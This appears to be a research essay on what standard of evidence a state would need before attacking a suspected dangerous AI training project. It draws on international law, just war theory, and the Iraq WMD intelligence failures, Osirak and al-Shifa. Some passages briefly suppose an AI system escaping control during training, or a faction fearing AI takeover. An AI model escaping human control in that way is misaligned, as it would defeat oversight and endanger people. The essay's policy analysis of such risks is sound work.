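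Green infers from *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* that the Court was moving towards clear and convincing evidence, and he thinks *Armed Activities* undid much of that progress. He admits that the judgments never state the standard he reads into them. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) reads the Court more charitably, treating its varied phrases as different wordings of a few familiar standards. *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication* argues that the outcome often depends on which side's evidence a tribunal finds more persuasive, and criticizes this. These cases don't give a government planning a strike an exact standard, though they show that matching serial numbers on nearby mines were not enough, even after a ship had been hit.

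An older case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), is more helpful to an accuser. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and Britain couldn't get direct proof of who was responsible. The Court said a state in this position should have "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", although it also said the evidence must "leave no room for reasonable doubt". A state worried about a foreign data centre has the same difficulty, because the best evidence is on its rival's territory. But Britain was suing over harm that had already happened. The Court also ruled that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty when it swept the channel to collect mines as evidence.

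### The case for clear and convincing evidence

In *Rules of Evidence for the Use of Force* (2006), the American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that the law should set the standard of proof, because clearer rules leave states less discretion and are more likely to restrain them. She proposes requiring clear and convincing evidence, and supports this standard with governments' own statements. Green reports that she found several cases in which the United States claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence for its attacks, including those on Libya in 1986, Iraq in 1993, and Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. If the United States thought it had to claim evidence this strong, other countries can reasonably ask it to meet that standard.

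The argument's weakness is that a government can claim to have convincing evidence when it has none. The 1998 attack on a Sudanese factory became notorious for this reason. Green also concedes that one country's practice does not make law.

Green reaches the same standard by rejecting a balance of probabilities as too weak for a finding that gives a state legal permission to start using force, and proof beyond reasonable doubt as unrealistic for a state that needs to defend itself. *Shaping an Obama Doctrine* (2011), an article in the Temple Law Review, extends the standard to attacks that have not yet happened. It recommends that presidents not use pre-emptive force without clear and convincing evidence that the enemy will attack, because the effects of striking first are so hard to predict.

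Green's standard is hard to extend to preventive force because his argument is about whether an attack has taken place and who carried it out. He doesn't demand more proof because a state under attack can't wait, and this reason is much weaker when the danger is years away. Preventive force arguably needs a higher standard than clear and convincing evidence, even though evidence about the future will usually be worse.

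Some governments have moved toward a looser standard. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) describes speeches in 2016 and 2017 in which senior American, British and Australian law officers all said that a state needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. The phrase comes from the British lawyer Sir Daniel Bethlehem. The article argues that it may require less than the balance of probabilities, and notes that the International Criminal Court uses "reasonable basis" as the test for opening an investigation. Bethlehem himself set a stricter test in a footnote, where he wrote that credible information must be able to support the conclusion "with a high degree of confidence". The three governments adopted the looser phrase, and a government that wanted to act quickly would probably rely on it.

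### Force against states that might have weapons

In *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, Waxman (2009) asks how the law should handle cases in which a hostile country may have weapons of mass destruction and nobody outside can be sure. For Waxman, the hard cases are those in which reasonable people disagree about the intelligence and no investigation can settle the matter to a high level of certainty.

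In *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, Waxman (2012) compares two American presentations to the Security Council. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson showed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. About forty years later, Colin Powell presented circumstantial evidence that Iraq probably had banned weapons, but it fell far short of certainty. Waxman expects future cases to look more like Powell's, and the case against a suspected AI project probably would.

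Waxman compares three approaches. On the traditional view, only the Security Council may authorise force against a country acquiring such weapons, unless a specific attack is imminent. This protects countries from being attacked over false alarms, but a threatened state whose evidence doesn't persuade the Council has to live with the danger. The unilateralist school gives states a broader right to strike first. That makes missed threats less likely, but it leaves much more to the judgement of the government that wants to attack.

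Waxman prefers a third approach, which he calls "reasonable necessity". A state could use force without the Council's approval, but only if the need for it was objectively reasonable. Sincere belief in the threat would not be enough. He intends this as a narrow exception to the Council's authority and thinks the exception and that authority can strengthen each other. This is plausible, because a government that expects others to examine its evidence has a reason to take it to the Council first.

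It is hard to decide how much certainty is reasonable. Waxman argues that rules of evidence reflect policy choices about how to balance the risks and discourage the spread of weapons. He also says that having or seeking the weapons is not enough to justify force, since the threat depends partly on what the other side intends. His approach therefore applies better to the fear that a rival will use AI to dominate others than to the fear of an accident.

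One of these policy choices is how to treat a state that refuses to dispel suspicion. Holding the refusal against it encourages openness and stops a secretive government from benefiting from gaps in the evidence that it created. But if the refusal counts for too much, the accused state has to prove its innocence.

How much a refusal should count depends on how often harmless projects also refuse. Suppose again that 2% of similar-looking projects are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous ones refuse to explain themselves. If 60% of harmless projects refuse too, because they have trade or military secrets to protect, a refusal raises the probability of danger from 2% to only about 3%. If 5% of harmless projects refuse, it rises to 27%. Refusal would therefore be much stronger evidence against a country that had agreed to answer questions, as members of the MIRI treaty would, than against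 one that had not.

### What a government must know before a preventive war

Philosophers usually judge wars by the conditions of just war theory, such as a just cause and the exhaustion of other options. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, objects that these conditions describe what must be true and neglect what a government must know. He imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do it again and has just received a weapon that would kill you all at once. No police will help, and you don't know when he will use it. Dipert thinks you may strike first if you have strong enough grounds for believing he will attack.

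For a country, he lists four facts:

1. The threat to its existence is substantial.
2. An attack will eventually come.
3. That attack will be unjustified.
4. Waiting until after the enemy's first strike would seriously increase the risk.

The government must have strong, objective grounds for believing each of them. This is demanding, because small doubts about the four add up.

Dipert wants the evidence of the enemy's hostility and weapons to be overwhelming and "all but certain". The government must have made a reasonable effort to find evidence against its own view, and its sources must usually have been right in the past. If like-minded countries with their own intelligence remain unconvinced, he takes this as strong evidence that the government hasn't met the standard.

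Dipert says, roughly, that the justification for war grows with the product of the probability of an enemy attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting. This resembles the expected-loss calculation, except that each factor must also exceed a minimum. A graver threat lowers the standard somewhat, but "somewhat likely" is never enough. He therefore rejects the argument that a tiny chance of extinction can justify a war.

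A government can meet Dipert's standard and still be wrong. He thinks it was highly rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, although it didn't. He doubts that those weapons alone would have justified the invasion, and he thinks the evidence for nuclear or biological weapons almost certainly fell short.

The strongest objection is that governments would apply the standard badly. The philosopher David Luban fears that permission for preventive war would make wars frequent and routine. A frightened government will easily persuade itself that its evidence is overwhelming. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, adds that states are notoriously bad at understanding their adversaries' intentions and predicting their actions.

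Dipert uses computer simulations of a repeated game in which two players can attack or hold back. Players that sometimes struck first often did better than players that only retaliated, and some of these strategies reduced total destruction. But total destruction rose when much more than 10% of the preventive attacks were mistaken. Dipert suggests that a government might need to be right about 90% of the time, though he says the figure depends heavily on the numbers he put in.

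Dipert's simulations don't really address Luban's worry, which is about governments that don't know how often they are wrong. Dipert gave his players a set chance of detecting an attack that their opponent was going to make within the next move or two, and fixed their rate of false alarms. Players in a repeated game also survive their mistakes, which countries might not do in a nuclear war. Dipert's better reply is that a country that renounced preventive force altogether would let its enemies build devastating weapons undisturbed. That is a good reason to keep the option, but it doesn't establish how much proof a government needs.

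### An undeclared data centre

Suppose satellites find a building with enough power and cooling for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The host government hasn't declared the building and won't discuss it. At full speed, that many chips would pass the limit in the MIRI draft in under three hours. But the chips could also be running existing AI models for customers, forecasting the weather or doing secret but ordinary military work.

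The table gives a rough judgement of the highest standard that an accuser could meet for each claim.

| Claim | From outside | With several independent inside sources |
|---|---|---|
| It is a large data centre | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| It could train a leading AI system | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| It is training one now | Reasonable suspicion | Clear and convincing |
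| That system will be dangerous | Reasonable suspicion at most | Reasonable suspicion, perhaps the balance of probabilities |
| The owner will use it against other countries | None | Balance of probabilities, or higher if the sources obtain actual plans |

Better sources help a great deal in finding out what people in the building are doing, but much less in predicting whether the resulting system will be dangerous.

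O'Connell's standard would rule out an attack, since there is no clear and convincing evidence of an armed attack. The three governments' looser standard would probably rule it out too, because they would have a reasonable basis for suspecting a training run but not for concluding that an armed attack was imminent. Waxman's approach might allow force if the inside sources found plans for aggression, though Dipert would want near certainty about those plans. None of these standards would permit an attack just because the building is large, secret and unexplained.

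### Can a training run be an imminent threat?

If a state plans to use a finished AI system as a weapon, training the system is like building the weapon, and the attack becomes imminent only later. The system may also escape everyone's control during training, without anybody deciding to attack. Such an accident could happen sooner than any planned attack, but it is hard to call it an "armed attack" under Article 51.

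Some lawyers think imminence is more flexible than the Caroline test suggests. A second article in Just Security quotes dictionary definitions of "imminent" that include "hanging threateningly over one's head" and "mediate rather than immediate". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, finds that the rules on timing are still changing, particularly for terrorist groups and weapons of mass destruction. Missiles can arrive within minutes, so a state that waits for visible preparations may have no time to respond.

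On the "last window of opportunity" reading, which lawyers associate with Schmitt (2003) among others, a threat counts as imminent when the defender is about to lose its last chance to stop it. In Dipert's example, an enemy will get a devastating weapon in a week, but the defender will have lost most of its own ability to attack by tomorrow. He thinks the defender is permitted to strike today, though it is not yet in danger.

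This reading fits AI quite well. Bombing the data centre might stop a system that is still in training. Once training is finished, the owner can copy the system to other sites, so destroying the data centre achieves little. The last chance to use force could therefore come before anyone has used the system or even tested it properly.

Critics reply that the window depends partly on the attacker. If two countries have the same evidence about a project, the one with weaker missiles will lose its chance sooner and could claim the right to attack earlier. A country falling behind in AI could say its window is closing every time its rival builds a data centre, and the rival could say the same about any plan to sabotage its own projects. Outsiders would struggle to check these claims, because the intelligence behind them is usually secret. In October 2002, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authority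 of the President Under Domestic and International Law* concluded that anticipatory self-defence could justify force against Iraq, which shows how far government lawyers can stretch the idea.

A closing window is a reason to act now if the threat is real, but it doesn't make the threat more likely, so a government would still have to prove the threat separately. With AI, the best evidence of what a system can do often comes from testing it after training, when its owner may already have made copies. A government that follows the last-window reading would have to attack before seeing those results.

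## Why was the intelligence on Iraq's weapons wrong?

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their main public reason was that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but he had destroyed his stocks more than a decade earlier. The weapons claim is probably the best-documented false alarm in modern history, because investigators later read the secret assessments and searched the country.

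The US Senate Intelligence Committee and Lord Butler's review in Britain both reported in July 2004. The Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched Iraq for the weapons and reported that autumn. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, called the American agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the war did not report until 2016. The WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, explains in detail how each mistake happened and sets out what the Survey Group found.

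### What the October 2002 estimate claimed

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, in which any agency can record a dissent. Senators asked for one on Iraq in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's WMD, according to the Senate committee's chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They normally take several months to write an estimate but finished this one in about three weeks. The WMD Commission thinks the rush made little difference to the conclusions.

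The main judgements in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) came with confidence levels:

| Judgement | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High that it has them | It destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
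| Iraq has biological weapons, and most of the programme is larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | It destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had no mobile laboratories |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's 150 km limit | High | Correct, though it had kept no Scud missiles |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | It made no attempt to rebuild after 1991 |

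The agencies had low confidence in their judgements about when Saddam would use his weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he was holding back from terrorist attacks on America for the time being, because getting caught would give Washington a stronger cause for war. They were much more confident about what weapons Iraq had than about what it would do, but a preventive war needs evidence of both. Dipert requires strong grounds for believing that an attack will eventually come, and the estimate would not have met that standard even if Iraq had possessed every weapon it described.

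The agencies also judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes. Analysts can have good reasons to think this, but holding this belief firmly is risky because every search that finds nothing will seem to confirm it.

Three days after the secret estimate, the CIA published a version for the public. The Senate committee's chapter on the *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* calls the key judgements in the two versions almost identical, but the public one left out some of the agencies' doubts. "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" in the secret text became "Baghdad hides large portions" in the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The public version also omitted the agencies' statement that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The public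 could not compare the two until July 2003, after the invasion, when the White House released excerpts of the secret text. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the missing words.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on an order for aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of these high-strength alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for a small artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, agreed with the Department of Energy.

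Every agency accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuges, so the important question was whether they were better suited to centrifuges or rockets. The WMD Commission thinks analysts could have answered it at the time. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused in September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

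Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes also didn't look like those of a country with a secret bomb programme. The State Department's dissent in the estimate cited the huge quantities and the unusual lack of secrecy. The Energy Department estimated that enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size, and Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise tube.

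The Energy Department dissented on the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other purchases and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore covered two groups that each rejected the other's best evidence. Only the State Department held that the evidence did not make a compelling case.

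The Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It found some inconsistencies, such as Iraq accepting cruder local tubes while still trying to buy precise ones abroad, and attributed much of this to bureaucracy and fear of senior officials. Some engineers had apparently asked for tight specifications to look effective. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed that, which is a reason not to infer too much from technical details that seem excessive for an innocent purpose.

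### "Curveball" and the mobile laboratories

In the late 1990s the agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they judged that it did have them, largely because of one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him describing mobile factories for biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access to him.

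The Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed reports from the Iraqi informant Curveball, but thought checking his honesty was someone else's job. Warnings did reach the CIA. In May 2000 an American who met him to arrange a medical evaluation noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had claimed he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, which believed much of his story, wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure put up to deceive them.

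The estimate's drafters cited several sources for the laboratories, but all except Curveball had supplied only one report each. The Defense Department had already declared one of these men a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report. Another took back his story after the invasion. The drafters also called Curveball "credible", meaning that his account was technically plausible, but a chemical engineer could give a plausible description of a laboratory that did not exist.

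In the autumn of 2002 an official of the foreign intelligence service warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. In December the division's officers argued that nobody should rely on him. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and the analyst's view prevailed. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council. The division chief says he raised the doubts about Curveball beforehand with the CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin. Tenet denies it, and McLaughlin says he remembers no warning. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

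After the invasion, analysts checked Curveball's story in Iraq and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. He said he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. American interviewers did not question him until March 2004, and the CIA withdrew his reports two months later. Two captured trailers that had looked like the laboratories he had described turned out to be for making hydrogen.

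### Uranium from Niger

The estimate also reported, outside its key judgements, that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore" in Africa. This claim was based mainly on a foreign intelligence service's reports of a deal for up to 500 tons from Niger. In the same document, the State Department called the African claims "highly dubious". Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, had gone to Niger for the CIA in February 2002. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, but also recalled a 1999 Iraqi delegation that he thought wanted to discuss uranium, so Wilson's trip did not settle the matter.

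In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what looked like the paperwork for the deal. State Department analysts soon warned that it might be fake. The CIA had still not examined it when President Bush, citing the British government, mentioned African uranium in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. The IAEA saw at once that the documents were forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

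The forgeries affected the estimate less than their later fame suggests, because only the Energy Department gave much weight to the reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Butler's review judged the British claim that Iraq had done so well founded, because Britain had other intelligence about it. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

### Chemical weapons and tanker trucks

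For most of the 1990s the agencies thought that Iraq could restart chemical weapons production but had not done so. In 2002 they decided that it had restarted, mainly because of satellite photographs of trucks at ammunition depots. The WMD Commission reconstructs the reasoning:

1. The photographs showed a distinctive type of tanker truck that had carried chemical weapons in the 1980s.
2. The trucks were therefore probably moving chemical weapons.
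3. There were so many of them that Iraq must have issued the weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, it must have restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step is an observation. If an analyst thought each of the other three was 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion would be about 51% likely, but the agencies stated as fact that Iraq had resumed production. The commission calls this "layering", building one judgement on another without accounting for the uncertainty in the earlier one. The trucks could have been carrying water or standing by for fires, and a later review of one of the most suspicious sites found ordinary maintenance and supply work.

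Even the increase in traffic may have been an illusion. In March 2002 American satellites began photographing suspected weapons sites and depots much more often, and analysts began to see more trucks the same month. Many of them didn't know that the satellites were taking more pictures. One of the sites they found most suspicious hadn't been observed regularly before, so they didn't know what level of activity was normal there.

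The estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent also came from several layers of inference. Its lower end rested on gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had once made. For the upper end, analysts considered how much Iraq had owned before 1991 and how much it could deliver. Some specialists had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's invented reports about germ weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too, so his reports ended up supporting high-confidence judgements about both.

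### What the UN inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002, four years after their predecessors left. By the time they withdrew in March 2003, Hans Blix's team had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found a few empty chemical warheads. They also found missiles that flew further than the UN allowed, and began supervising their destruction. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no active programme to make them. Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had left important questions unanswered and that he needed months more to resolve them. The IAEA, which handled nuclear matters separately, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

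All this did little to change the American judgements. A separate estimate in January 2003 repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tonnes. The next month the CIA listed 21 biological agents that Iraq might use against invading troops. It still described the rocket explanation for the tubes as a probable "cover story". The agencies did retreat on one point, their suspicion that Iraq was planning drone attacks on the United States. They had suspected this because one of Iraq's buyers had tried to get American mapping software, but the software had apparently come as part of a package with the autopilots. By March the CIA regarded the matter as an open question.

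Four months of inspections could reasonably have left an analyst believing that Iraq had hidden weapons, though less firmly than before. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst was 90% sure of the weapons and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. After an unsuccessful search, the analyst should have been about 82% sure. If the inspectors' chance was 80%, the analyst should have been about 64% sure.

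### Mistaking missing evidence for concealment

The agencies had underestimated Iraq before, and their analysts had resolved not to be fooled again. In November 1990 the agencies judged Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large nuclear programme that they had mostly missed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, and Iraq then admitted to far more biological weapons than anyone had estimated.

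Intelligence analysts overcorrected. The WMD Commission thinks it was reasonable for them to assume at first that Iraq still had weapons, but says this assumption became so fixed that they required proof that the weapons did not exist. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them otherwise. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation.

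UN inspectors had searched for the mobile laboratories for years and found nothing, which, according to one memorandum for a senior policymaker, "indicate[d] they are well hidden". But the failed search could not be evidence that the laboratories existed. If finding a laboratory would make the programme more likely, then failing to find one has to make it less likely. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the failed search was weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

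Analysts also leaned towards the worst case because they expected American troops to face these weapons soon. This is sensible when deciding whether to issue gas masks, which do little harm if there is no gas, but a decision to invade needs a much higher standard of evidence. They did not tell the estimate's readers that they had leaned this way.

In twelve years, the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons, either to escape sanctions or for any other reason. An official responsible for the region said it would have been hard to publish one even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

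### Why Saddam did not clear himself

After the Gulf War, the UN told Iraq to give up its banned weapons before sanctions could end. Saddam at first expected to hide much of what he had, but the inspections were more thorough than he anticipated, so in the summer of 1991 he had large quantities of weapons secretly destroyed. Iraq did not document the destruction properly, so it couldn't later prove its claim that the weapons were gone.

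The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed so that it would lift sanctions, but also wanted Iran and other enemies to think he might still be armed. His officials therefore obstructed inspectors even when they had nothing incriminating to hide. The disclosures that followed Kamil's defection made matters worse by showing that earlier declarations had been false.

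Duelfer thought that probably only six or seven senior officials knew Saddam had ended the programmes. Saddam told his military commanders this in December 2002, three months before the invasion, but many of them apparently still thought he was keeping chemical weapons in reserve. A spy among Iraq's generals might therefore have reported in good faith that the weapons existed. One human source came close to the truth, reporting that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons because in the Middle East this would be tantamount to suicide.

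Iraq shows that a state can have strong reasons to refuse cooperation even if it lacks the suspected weapons. Saddam rejected inspections that might have prevented a war. A government judging a secretive rival should therefore ask whom else the rival is trying to impress or deter.

### Was the mistake reasonable, or did politics cause it?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that the agencies' conclusion was plausible but that they were far too certain of it. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and endured years of sanctions that he could apparently have ended by cooperating. Active weapons programmes explained this behaviour better than any alternative proposed at the time. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their conclusion.

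The WMD Commission mostly agrees. It says the agencies should have been "less wrong" and franker about what they didn't know, but that in many ways the only sensible conclusion was that Iraq could still make chemical weapons. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons. The commission thinks a fair reading of the evidence would have favoured the view that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, and that the remaining evidence for a nuclear programme was thin. The State Department's analysts, who had much the same information, declined to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

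Lower confidence might not have prevented the war. A drop from 95% to 65% would stop a government that required 80% certainty before invading, but not one that required only 50%. Lower confidence would also have made waiting more attractive, because inspectors were in the country, were learning more each week, and had asked for more time.

Many critics put less weight on these errors of reasoning than on political pressure. They think the Bush administration wanted a war and let its analysts know which answers would be welcome. The inquiries mostly rejected the direct form of this charge:

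- The Senate committee found no evidence in 2004 that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, though some Democratic members disagreed.
- Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion in Britain, but criticised the government for publishing the intelligence without adequate warnings about its limits.
- The Iraq Survey Group was investigating Iraq's weapons and did not rule on political pressure.
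- Robb and Silberman found no political pressure on the assessments, and the analysts they asked all denied having changed a judgement because of it.
- Chilcot found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of the government's dossier on Iraq's weapons, but said ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

These findings do not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes Robb and Silberman's admission that they were "not authorized to investigate" that question. Time's *No Holds Barred* noted that they had declined to judge whether senior officials exaggerated the intelligence. A second Senate report, in 2008, found that many official statements about the weapons reflected the faulty intelligence, but that claims of a partnership between Iraq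 and al-Qaeda went beyond it.

Analysts can also respond to a political mood without being ordered to, and may not notice they are doing so. The Energy Department's representative told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. He then admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't. After the invasion, CIA managers were slow to disown Curveball, partly because they worried about how this would look to their superiors and the White House.

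Jervis doubted that politics was the main cause. Analysts had believed Iraq had the weapons under President Clinton, and so had agencies in countries that opposed the war. The CIA also largely resisted political pressure over Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda, where that pressure was heaviest. His argument is convincing about why analysts believed in the weapons at all, but less so about why they became more certain in 2002, or why so few reconsidered when inspectors kept finding nothing. Politics probably played a larger part in those later failures, since by then an agency that changed its mind would have contradicted the case for a war its government was preparing.

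### What Iraq suggests about AI

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the war in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, though he says he is not an expert on it. Like the critics, he attributes the false belief about Iraq's weapons partly to political pressure and confirmation bias. He adds that people outside the administration deferred to it too much because they could not see its classified evidence.

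Shlegeris is mainly interested in how the decision to invade became possible. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, supporters of overthrowing Saddam were one faction among several in the administration. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they made rogue states and terrorism seem far more frightening, which strengthened the faction that had been warning about both. Shlegeris suggests that an AI disaster, even one far short of extinction, could similarly strengthen people who fear an AI takeover. Governments might then adopt extreme measures with little connection to what had gone wrong. He also warns that such a faction might choose bad policies or carry them out terribly.

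A reader of the post gives DeepSeek as a smaller example. When the Chinese company trained an excellent model with relatively little compute, many people argued that this made American export controls on chips more important. The reader thinks the news probably strengthened opponents of the controls anyway, because it made the existing policy look ineffective.

This part of the comparison seems sound. A government that already wanted to stop a rival's AI project could use an accident elsewhere to justify doing so, and a frightened public might not ask whether the rival was involved. Intelligence agencies that had just missed a dangerous system would be tempted to overcorrect, as they did with Iraq.

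The tubes are another close parallel. Every agency agreed that they could be used in centrifuges, and everyone would agree that a large cluster of AI chips could train a powerful system. In both cases, it is harder to show that the dangerous use is more likely than the ordinary ones. An analyst could have mostly answered that question for the tubes by looking up the dimensions of a rocket, but there is no similar way to check how dangerous an unfinished AI system will turn out to be.

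The intelligence on Iraq could also be proved wrong. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group visited the suspected sites, questioned the scientists and established that there were no weapons. If a government bombed a data centre during a training run, investigators might recover the chips and interview the staff, but they could not examine the system the government feared, because it would never have existed. The government's analysts could go on believing they had been right, and might use the same reasoning to justify the next attack.

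## What happened in other cases where states acted, or held back, on uncertain evidence?

American analysts overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 partly because they had underestimated them before 1991. The 2003 war alone might suggest that governments should simply demand more proof, but doing so would not have corrected the earlier mistake. This section therefore considers the mistake before 1991 and three later cases, in Sudan, Syria and Iran. These cases are not a fair sample, because outsiders usually learn the truth about a suspected weapons programme only after a war, a defection or an inspection, and other false alarms and missed threats may remain unknown.

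### Iraq before 1991

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. For the rest of the decade IAEA inspectors visited the site, usually twice a year, and each time found that the uranium Iraq had declared was still there. They did not look for undeclared material, even in other buildings at the same site.

Meanwhile Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium. One of its methods used giant electromagnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. American engineers had used this method in the Second World War, then abandoned it because it consumed so much electricity. Western agencies were mostly watching for imports of centrifuge parts, but Iraq could make much of the equipment for the older method itself.

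In autumn 1990, after invading Kuwait in August, Iraq began a crash programme to make a single bomb from its reactor fuel. It hoped to finish in 1991, though outside experts doubt that it would have met the deadline. In November, inspectors again found the declared uranium in place, and American agencies still thought an Iraqi bomb was years away. President George H. W. Bush told American troops that month that anyone who thought Saddam was years from a bomb might be seriously underestimating his progress. Many critics thought Bush was looking for another reason to fight.

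When the United States and its allies went to war in January 1991 to free Kuwait, their initial list of bombing targets included two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's survey of the war. In June 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence chased a convoy of trucks carrying magnets used to enrich uranium, while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within days, but its crash programme to build a bomb stayed secret until Hussein Kamil defected in 1995.

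A lower standard of evidence would have done little to help governments catch this threat, because they had almost no evidence to weigh. Inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, and analysts were watching for the wrong technology. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak may also have made the problem worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. If she is right, a raid based on suspicion helped create a real danger that was much harder to detect.

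### Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The Clinton administration said that the factory was involved in making nerve gas and was connected to Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Khartoum until 1996.

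Its main evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory had found that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the agent supposedly took the sample two months before the attack, that the laboratory tested it a month later, and that officials disclosed little else. Human Rights Watch says the government also cited intercepted communications. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA had concluded that only VX production could explain so much EMPTA in the soil, and had ruled out an accident.

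US officials said that the factory belonged to Sudan's state weapons industry, that Sudanese soldiers patrolled it, and that they had seen no commercial products from it. Journalists reached the ruins within hours. The Independent reported that the factory made medicines and belonged to a businessman, Salah Idris, who had bought it earlier that year.

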